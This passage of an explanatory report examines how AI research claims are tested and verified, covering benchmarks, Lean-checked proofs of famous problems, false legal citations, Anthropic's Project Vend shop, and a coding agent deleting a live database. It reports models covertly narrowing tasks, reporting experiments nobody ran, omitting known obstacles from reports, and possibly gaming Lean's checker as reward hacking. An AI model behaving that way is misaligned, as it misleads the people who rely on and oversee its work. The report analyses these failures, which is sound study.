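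Automatic checking still needs some human judgement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the problem Erdős posed. Epoch had to produce new formal versions of 17 of the problems, and Bloom checked each one himself.

All of these trials start with a question that a mathematician thought worth asking. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving results, but they have no concrete proposal for how to test this skill.

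### Physics problems whose answer key was wrong

Physics scores have changed so quickly that results from 2025 are mainly of historical interest. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) introduced 71 unpublished research challenges written by more than 50 physicists, and found that models fell far short of what physics research requires. EngDesign appeared in the same month, so its scores are also a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

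A newer test, TheoPhysEval, has 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that each take a leading expert about a day. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, started it after a model did better than he expected on a problem he had solved but never published. With access to the web and other tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) gives the other scores as 46 for Claude Opus 5.5, 34 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 21 for GLM 5.3. The scores changed little without web access.

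The team first scored Astra at just under 90%. To find out where the model had gone wrong, they had it compare its answers with the human ones, and it found subtle errors in the human answers. *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the physicist Andreas Karch admitted one of the faulty answers was his. The other models also failed the only problem Astra missed, an ambiguously worded one that required finding the differential equation behind a given curve.

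The revised score is probably close to right, because the team consulted experts before changing the answers. But experts' mistakes can make a capable model look worse than it is, and they would have been harder to correct in a field with no definite answers. The problems also tested known methods, and someone had already worked out what to calculate. The 98% score is strong evidence that Astra can do difficult calculations, but much weaker evidence that it could choose a research project.

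### The mistakes that experts describe

Experts in different fields often describe similar mistakes, such as working on the wrong question. In First Proof's June round, one problem was to determine whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but Momus, a harness from Princeton University, tried to prove that it doesn't and spent most of its solution verifying a condition it did not need. Technical faults corrupted parts of the Momus run, which may have contributed. In the Carnegie Mellon study, systems covertly narrowed the task 21 times. The agent assigned to design a detector for changed data did something similar, though openly, when it argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

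Models also rely on unchecked assumptions. Another June problem involved independent events that each happen with probability $p$ and have weights that add up to 1. The task was to find the values of $p$ for which the events that happen have a total weight of at least $p$ with probability at least $p$. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, based its answer on a false general claim, which it attributed to earlier papers that do not seem to contain it. The referees often saw solutions that proved the routine parts in detail but skipped the hardest step, sometimes by calling it standard.

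On the same problem, ProofCouncil proved a result that the referees thought was new, but missed a link to a known conjecture. Published work on that conjecture would have given the answer for every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. The mathematicians who set the problem describe noticing this link as their main idea, so a person could easily have missed it too.

A third mistake is to overlook a constraint. In a problem about Möbius bands, which are strips joined into a loop with a half twist, Momus used a theorem that applies only to maps that preserve the strip's lengths, but the problem was about maps that change them. An engineer would make the same mistake by using a formula for steel beams on a material that bends differently. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments overlooked simpler constraints, such as the page limit and the time they had left.

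Overstated conclusions were most serious in the machine-learning and science projects, where a paper can report experiments that nobody ran or draw a general conclusion from a few failures. A false claim in a proof is easier to expose because a referee can look for a counterexample. Poor citation was more of a problem in the mathematical solutions. In June, some followed a published paper almost line by line without citing it, and in October only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

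People make all of these mistakes too. In First Proof's June round, a referee also read the human solutions, and some needed revision. To find out whether models make such mistakes more often, the same experts would have to grade human and model attempts made under the same limits, without knowing which were which.

### Does automatic checking explain the difference?

The results do not show a simple pattern of models doing worse on work that only people can judge, although we might expect one because models train on problems that a program can check.

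| Test | Task | Who or what checks it | Best system's result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| TheoPhysEval | Calculation that takes an expert about a day | Answer key | 49 of 50 |
| First Proof, October | Proof that people have found but not published | Expert referees | 9 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Proof that nobody had found | Lean | 2 of 68 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Question from an unpublished research paper | Original authors | 0 of 2 |
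| Carnegie Mellon | Open problem in physics, chemistry or materials | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 15 |

The systems did far worse on the Erdős problems than on First Proof, almost certainly because the Erdős problems are much harder. Automatic checking therefore can't be the only factor, since it would have favored the Erdős problems. Difficulty could also explain why the agents failed at research projects that had taken people months, and Kirgis and colleagues used older models.

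The claim also combines two kinds of work that differ in how much experts agree. Experts mostly agree on what makes a proof correct, even though a proof written in ordinary language takes a lot of work to check. They agree much less on what makes a research question interesting or an experiment worth running. Skills that models learn on mathematics that can be checked automatically may carry over to proofs that only people can check, but help little with choosing experiments.

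Comparing different parts of the same project is fairer because the topic and the time available are the same. In both of Kirgis and colleagues' main runs, one model did well at getting code to work and badly at deciding what to do with the results. This may be because a program that crashes gives an immediate warning, while a badly chosen dataset does not. But choosing good experiments may simply be harder than fixing code, as it often is for people.

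The agents did not start again even though the model reviewers repeatedly rated their papers as not good enough, which is another reason to doubt that a missing check was the only problem. Even a reliable verifier can't supply a better idea. We also don't know how good these reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

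An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give several agents the question about changed data, with equal time and money, and show only half of them an automatic score for each detector they built. Experts who did not know which agents had seen the scores would grade all the papers. If both groups did equally badly, the lack of automatic feedback would not explain the failures. If the agents that saw the scores built better detectors but wrote equally poor papers, the scores would have helped only with the part of the work they measured.

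## How scientific claims made with AI have been checked

First Proof found its referees before any system had tried the problems. By contrast, when a company announces a discovery, other people can only start checking it afterwards, and the company has already chosen which results to publish. A computer can now often check a mathematical proof within days, even one too long for anyone to read, but checking a new material or medical treatment takes far longer.

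### What a proof assistant certifies

Lean, which checks the answers in Epoch AI's Erdős test, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a one-line example:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

Here `one_plus_one` is the name, `1 + 1 = 2` is the statement, and `rfl` is the proof, which works because Lean computes the same value for each side.

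A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from results it has already checked or from axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. Lean has three standard axioms, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends printing a list of the axioms a proof uses. If the writer has skipped a step, the list includes an extra entry, `sorryAx`.

The kernel is also a program, but it applies fixed logical rules, whereas a language model works with probabilities, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. This matters because Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, as Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog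 Xena.

Checking a proof by computer used to take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that equal spheres can't be packed more tightly than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and were still only "99% sure" it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which he estimates took about 20 person-years in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

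The kernel only checks the formal statement it receives, which may not be the one its author had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers and rules out any solution of $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard shows how someone could mistranslate it by writing "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Lean would then accept a three-line disproof:

1. Suppose that $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and all $n \ge 3$.
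2. Then, for $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$, we have $0^3 + 0^3 \ne 0^3$.
3. But $0^3 + 0^3 = 0 = 0^3$, so the supposition is false.

The reasoning is correct, but it refutes only the mistranslation.

People can also trick Lean on purpose. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, redefined the plus sign to mean multiplication, after which Lean accepted a proof that 1 + 0 = 0. The official checking tools did not catch this at the time. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof could learn similar tricks, a form of reward hacking.

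Anyone who knows Lean can spot the mistake with Fermat's Last Theorem, but some statements need thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the list left out a group, for instance, the statement would be false and so impossible to prove.

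That argument doesn't apply when a mistake makes a theorem easier to prove, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026) warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new or whether anyone will learn from it.

### Erdős problems with existing solutions

In October 2025, it was claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. In fact, GPT-5 had searched the web and found other people's solutions, which had gone unnoticed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI then explained that the point was to show how such tools help researchers find and connect existing knowledge. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) connects the claim with a paper that OpenAI published on 20 November, after the claim was made.

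Lean could not have exposed this mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the result is new. Someone had to compare the answers with the literature. That comparison can show that a result is old but can't prove it is new, since the searcher may have missed a paper. The episode is evidence that GPT-5 was good at searching, but it is not evidence of how models handle novel problems.

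In the same month, a Lean proof settled Erdős problem 707, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon had ChatGPT write the proof. In his slides, de Moura, who created Lean, presents the result as an example of why a verifier matters, since nobody has to trust ChatGPT to accept the proof.

On 30 November 2025, Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. Proof-checking software had confirmed the answer. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, pointed out that the problem has two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had described the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Without this condition, the answer follows from a known result. Aristotle's proof was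 valid and answered the question as Erdős had written it in those two papers, but it was not the breakthrough that the problem's age suggested.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For a fluid of constant density,

$$\frac{\partial \vec{u}}{\partial t} + (\vec{u}\cdot\nabla)\vec{u} = -\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2\vec{u} + \vec{f}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\vec{u} = 0$$

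where $\vec{u}$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure divided by the density, $\nu$ the viscosity and $\vec{f}$ any outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, which here means that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. There are four ways to win. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D are that a flow can break down if someone chooses a suitable smooth force.

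On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and an outside force sets off a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, though its total energy stays finite. Many headlines didn't mention that the result leaves open whether a flow could break down without such a force.

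About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost $6 million to $10 million. The proof is evidence of what the model can find in a huge search, but it doesn't measure how often any one answer is right.

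Two weeks later, mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct, mainly because the Lean code had compiled. They had learned little from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, and that it needs serious rewriting before it can help the field.

Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. They had already shown that the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down under an outside force. OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI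 had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used their prompts or proof. The company acknowledged a rumour connected with the pair, and it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach.

The dispute affects how much we can learn from the proof about novel problems, but not whether the proof is right. Finding a promising method is often the hardest part, and this method came from people. OpenAI's agents may still have found it without help from Buckmaster and Alpöge, since it was already in the literature.

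Hales includes the result in his list of formalised theorems. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, fewer than half of which had any Lean code. By mid-November, according to Buzzard, OpenAI had retracted three of them because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean version. Mehta gives the total as 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, possibly because that count excludes the three retracted papers.

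Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code were retracted, which is less than 1%. But this only includes errors that people have found, and checking a research paper can take weeks, so the true error rate could be much higher. A sign error is the kind of mistake that Lean catches, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before.

Having Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main result is right. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard thinks that is impressive in itself, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. But a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer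 had checked the proof of the conjecture.

For the other papers with code, someone still has to answer four questions:

- Does the Lean statement match the claim in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not another?
- Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done this for many of them, though he had no reason to expect failures.

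Compiling a proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He refused to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's skill at proving theorems but fear that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. One obvious risk is that later proofs will build on definitions nobody has checked.

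### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous claim so far has also had the most thorough check. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It concerns the zeta function, written $\zeta(s)$, where $s$ is a complex number. The formal statement is short:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0, \text{ then } \text{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \text{ unless } s = 1 \text{ or } s = -2, -4, -6, \dots$$

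$\text{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. The zeta function is known to be zero at the negative even numbers and has no finite value at 1.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary proof. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library, so Alpöge did not write it.

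| Buzzard's question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |

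Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one, as long as standard set theory is sound.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes the checks Sutherland ran at MIT. The Lean code uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the hypothesis or skip any steps. One independent checker took 28 minutes and another took just over three minutes. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland also tested the formal statement by checking whether the proof leads to a different statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

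Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and published the files and commands so that others could repeat them. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did so and found no errors. Independent checks matter here because Sutherland used Anthropic's own tool, and the company had an obvious interest in good news, having floated on the stock market that week. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof, so people don't have to rely on Anthropic's word.

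The proof could be wrong only if all these programs had missed the same kind of error or if Mathlib's short statement were wrong, and both are very unlikely. The certificate covers the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover a generalised version, but only for the family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This does not imply doubt about the proof, because the institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers an award. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI, and that in December the institute had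 still not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

Nobody fully understands the proof yet. Alpöge admits he published it before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein has written a draft explanation for other mathematicians.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced another proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still reading it. The 17 million lines took a day to check because they were in a form that a computer could verify. Mathematicians may still learn more from Masullo's draft if it turns out to be right.

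### Claims that need an experiment

The Navier–Stokes proof is about equations that real fluids don't follow exactly. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water and air are made of molecules, and no real fluid can move infinitely fast. To find out whether the equations predict the lift on a new wing, an aircraft designer still has to test a model of the wing in a wind tunnel.

Chip designers use formal proofs to check that a circuit design does what its specification requires, for instance that it adds any two numbers correctly. But the specification may leave out a situation that comes up in use, and the proof can't rule out a defect in the manufactured chip. No program can confirm a claim about the physical world by checking the reasoning alone, because some of the premises come from measurements.

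Scientists therefore rely on measurement, testing and replication. Suppose a model proposes 100 new alloys, 10 of which are stronger than the best existing one. A laboratory test detects 80% of the stronger alloys but passes 5% of the others by mistake. On average, it will pass 8 of the stronger alloys and 4.5 of the others, so only 64% of the alloys that pass are stronger. If a second laboratory makes the alloys that passed and tests them again, about 97% of those that pass both tests will be stronger.

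The second test adds this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If both laboratories use the same faulty sample or the same badly calibrated machine, they may repeat the mistake. Programmers have written Lean's checkers separately, which makes the checkers less likely to share a mistake. Two batches of an alloy may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, a problem that proofs avoid because every checker can be given the same file.

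The test also has to match the claim. A successful test on one dry afternoon is weak evidence that a bracket will last 20 years outdoors. The orbit model from the training experiments passed every test of prediction but produced a meaningless law of force.

A model's own account of an experiment is weaker still, as the false reports in the Carnegie Mellon study show. OpenAI reported a related problem in its system card for GPT-6.2, the safety document published with the model. According to the card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

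That sentence doesn't give a rate, so the problem could be rare, but it is still a warning about relying on a model's summary. An agent might run 100 simulations of a pump, find that 12 crash at high pressure, and report the average efficiency of the other 88. Every number in its report would be correct, but an engineer reading it would not learn that the pump may fail at high pressure. When a Lean proof leaves out a step, `sorryAx` appears in the list of axioms, but an experimental report has no such list, so someone has to look at the original data.

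The card also describes a more serious risk, that a model could give researchers misleading accounts of its experiments and these could influence later decisions. Models can also disclose their uncertainty. According to Anthropic, Claude recommended that a human number theorist check its findings after an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis produced only a partial result.

### Do simple mistakes count against a discovery?

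It is reasonable to be suspicious when a model that miscounts coffee mugs also produces a claimed proof of a famous theorem. How much the miscounting should lower our trust in the proof depends on how well someone has checked it. The calculation is the same as for the rare-disease alarms. Here $r$ is the chance that the claim is right before any check, and the check passes every correct claim but also some wrong ones.

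A hypothetical reader starts with $r = 80\%$ and lowers it to 40% after seeing the model's simple mistakes. The shares of wrong claims that pass are made-up numbers.

| Check | Wrong claims that pass | Chance of being right if $r$ = 80% | If $r$ = 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | All | 80% | 40% |
| Quick reading by an expert | 1 in 5 | 95% | 77% |
| Lean, with a check of the statement | 1 in 10,000 | 99.998% | 99.985% |

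Claude's simple mistakes halve the reader's confidence in an unchecked claim, but make almost no difference once the claim has been thoroughly checked. The fact that Claude sometimes fails at easy questions is therefore not a good reason to doubt the Riemann proof. A sceptic would have to find a fault in the formal statement or in the checkers.

A model's simple mistakes count against its unchecked claims, but some are more relevant than others. Miscounting mugs in a picture is mostly a visual error, so it has little to do with algebra. Advising someone to walk to the car wash is more relevant to an engineering design, because the model missed an unstated requirement. The best evidence is the model's record on similar work, such as the share of its earlier papers that turned out to be wrong.

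A mathematician who can write a 166-page proof can probably keep track of a minus sign, so a referee may read the routine parts quickly and concentrate on the difficult ones. This is risky with a model, because its skill at the difficult parts is weaker evidence that it got the easy ones right. The sign error in OpenAI's three retracted papers, for example, was an elementary mistake in advanced work.

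The Riemann proof is strong evidence that Claude can do original mathematics when a person works with it for weeks and Lean can reject invalid proofs, but much weaker evidence that Claude's next laboratory report will be accurate. Understanding AI notes that a model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

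## Failures recorded in systems in use

Records of mistakes that models make in real use can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for. Testers choose their tasks in advance and usually make them clear and complete, whereas people at work give a model vague instructions and forget to attach files. They also act on its answers, so a mistake can lead to a company losing its data or a prisoner being denied a fair hearing.

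Recorded failures are a poor guide to how common the problems are, because reports rarely include the number of times a model did the same job correctly. A thousand reported errors would mean a failure rate of one in ten over 10,000 uses, but one in 10,000 over 10 million uses. Many errors also go unreported, for instance when a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice at home. If only one error in 20 is reported, the 10 million uses produced 20,000 errors, or one in every 500 uses. More reports don't necessarily mean worse models. If reports double in a year while use grows fivefold, the rate of reported errors has fallen by 60%.

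### A database of false citations

Lawyers cite earlier rulings to support their arguments. A cited ruling either exists or doesn't, so invented ones are easier to count than most errors. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and AI in Paris, began a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such falsehoods. Most entries from spring 2026 list the AI tool only as "Implied", so they are of little use for comparing models.

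The database had 129 cases in about May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 712 at the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It had 2,334 by 23 November 2026, but new cases were becoming less frequent (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the slowdown, and he doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

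The decline may be smaller than it looks, because people keep finding older cases. The database lists 1,390 cases from 2026. It also lists 944 from earlier years, about a third more than it held at the end of 2025. If the third quarter's count also grows by a third, it will reach about 500. Courts also take time to rule, so a decision in September may concern a brief from the spring.

The true number of false citations is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most US rulings come from state trial courts, which seldom publish them where Charlotin could find them. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counts 933 cases, of the 2,203 then in the database, in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. These errors are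 harder to spot than invented rulings, which a quick search exposes, because someone has to read the cited authority to find them.

Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in over a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California (a complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit). But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own estimate on filings from Charlotin's database, so it may miss filings by people who use AI more carefully.

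AI use seems to be growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while cases fell, false citations per use have probably become less common, unless courts are missing more of them.

The records are also a poor basis for comparing groups of users. In a British collection of 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents, 64% involve people or companies without a lawyer, but Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that this doesn't show who makes mistakes more often.

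### Two rulings

The best-known case began when a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's knee on a flight to New York. He sued the airline, Avianca, which replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. His lawyer, Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. ChatGPT's first answer supported that argument but cited no rulings, and when he asked for specific cases, it produced fake ones, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

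Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, LoDuca, signed the documents. In the June 2023 sanctions ruling, *Mata v Avianca*, the judge found that LoDuca had sworn to an affidavit about the cases without making any inquiry. Extracts on The Volokh Conspiracy show that LoDuca also knew the firm's research tools were limited, and that even a quick look at his own affidavit would have shown him that one of the cases could not be found.

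This problem was rare because it combined an aviation treaty with bankruptcy law. ChatGPT probably had no suitable ruling to recall, which is a failure of knowledge. The instructions made the problem worse by asking it to argue one side and then produce examples. But the false cases stayed before the court because neither lawyer checked them properly.

In the second case, the false citations affected a court's decision. Hannah Payne, who had received a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. Land (2026), writing for the Supreme Court of Georgia in *Payne v. State*, explains that the prosecutor's brief against her cited some cases that did not exist and others that did not support the argument. The trial court relied on this brief to refuse Payne's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

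When Payne appealed, the prosecutor again cited cases that did not support her arguments. The state Supreme Court had listed nine, and the prosecutor identified 12 more that came from AI and that she had not verified, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. In May 2026 the court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. It also threw out the order denying Payne a new trial, so the trial court has to consider her request again.

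Requests for a new trial are routine after a serious conviction, so rarity doesn't obviously explain the errors, though some of the legal points may have been narrow. Inventing a case is a failure of knowledge, while misapplying a real one may be a failure of reasoning. Human checking failed three times, twice in the prosecutor's office and once in the trial court.

A warning about false quotations may not keep them out of a court filing. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had found false quotations in a draft written by Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

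### Where the law is sparse

Charlotin's database can't show whether errors are more common on points with few real rulings, because it doesn't record how many rulings exist on each point. Tests of older models suggest they are. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that errors were much less common for the most prominent tenth of US Supreme Court cases. According to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the same study found the fewest errors for the Supreme Court and the most for district courts.

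*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 requests for legal documents. About 25% of citations were false with early models, 1.23% with GPT-4o versions from mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1, not counting real cases that a model misapplied. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations each, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. GPT-4o models made the fewest errors even though they cited the least famous cases, so a better model can outweigh the effect of rarity.

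Looking up rulings reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

Demir tested how language models respond when no suitable legal authority exists, using 5,314 multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the correct answer with a similar but wrong one, so that the right choice was "none of the listed holdings". Six language models chose a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. Jev, a specialised model that gives a probability for each option, chose wrongly in only 30%, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did list the correct holding. A lawyer would usually prefer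 a mistaken "none", because it leads to an extra search rather than a false claim before a court.

### Counting every reference

Scientific papers allow something closer to a count of failures. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that don't exist. Some references had always failed to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the study measured the share that failed before language models came into wide use and counted only the increase since then.

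By August 2025, the share of references that were false had risen by 0.27 percentage points in a random sample of biomedical journal papers. In three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review), the rise ranged from 0.21 points in biology to 1.91 points in the social sciences. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 false references in 2025.

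These percentages cover all references, including the many that people found themselves, so they don't measure a model's error rate. If models supplied a tenth of the references in the journal papers, 2.7% of the models' references were false, and if they supplied a hundredth, 27% were. Authors could also remove false references before publishing. In earlier experiments, where nobody had removed the false ones, 20% to 91% of the references that models generated were false.

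Many papers each contained one or a few false references. Journals caught few of them, and 85% of those in a set of biology preprints remained in the published versions. The false references also tended to credit prominent scientists, who had 69% more publications than those credited in comparable real references. This pattern fits the theory that models tend to produce probable text. Citing a paper is a routine task, but most papers are rare in training data, so these errors are mainly failures of knowledge and checking. The data end before the newest models appeared.

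### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. The first version used, Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. The table lists some of the errors Anthropic described across the first two phases, with a likely cause for each.

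| Error | Likely cause | Rare case? |
|---|---|---|
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online | Reasoning | No |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had invented | Knowledge | No |
| Kept offering staff discounts when nearly all its customers were staff | Reasoning, and training to be agreeable | No |
| Was willing to agree a price now for onions to be delivered later, which US law forbids | Knowledge, or failure to apply it | Yes |

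In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and required Claude to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop then largely stopped losing money. Adding a second copy of Claude as a manager helped less, because the manager approved customers' requests for generous treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

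Better records and fixed procedures mostly corrected the routine errors. But Claude still favoured the onion contract until an employee mentioned the 1958 law against it. The experiment can't show how often Claude would make mistakes in ordinary use, because staff enjoyed trying to trick it and no person ran a similar shop for comparison.

### Coding agents that misread a live system

In early 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free data courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published an account of the incident. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and keeps a list of the ones it manages. He had changed computers and left this list on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the live site and began to build a duplicate.

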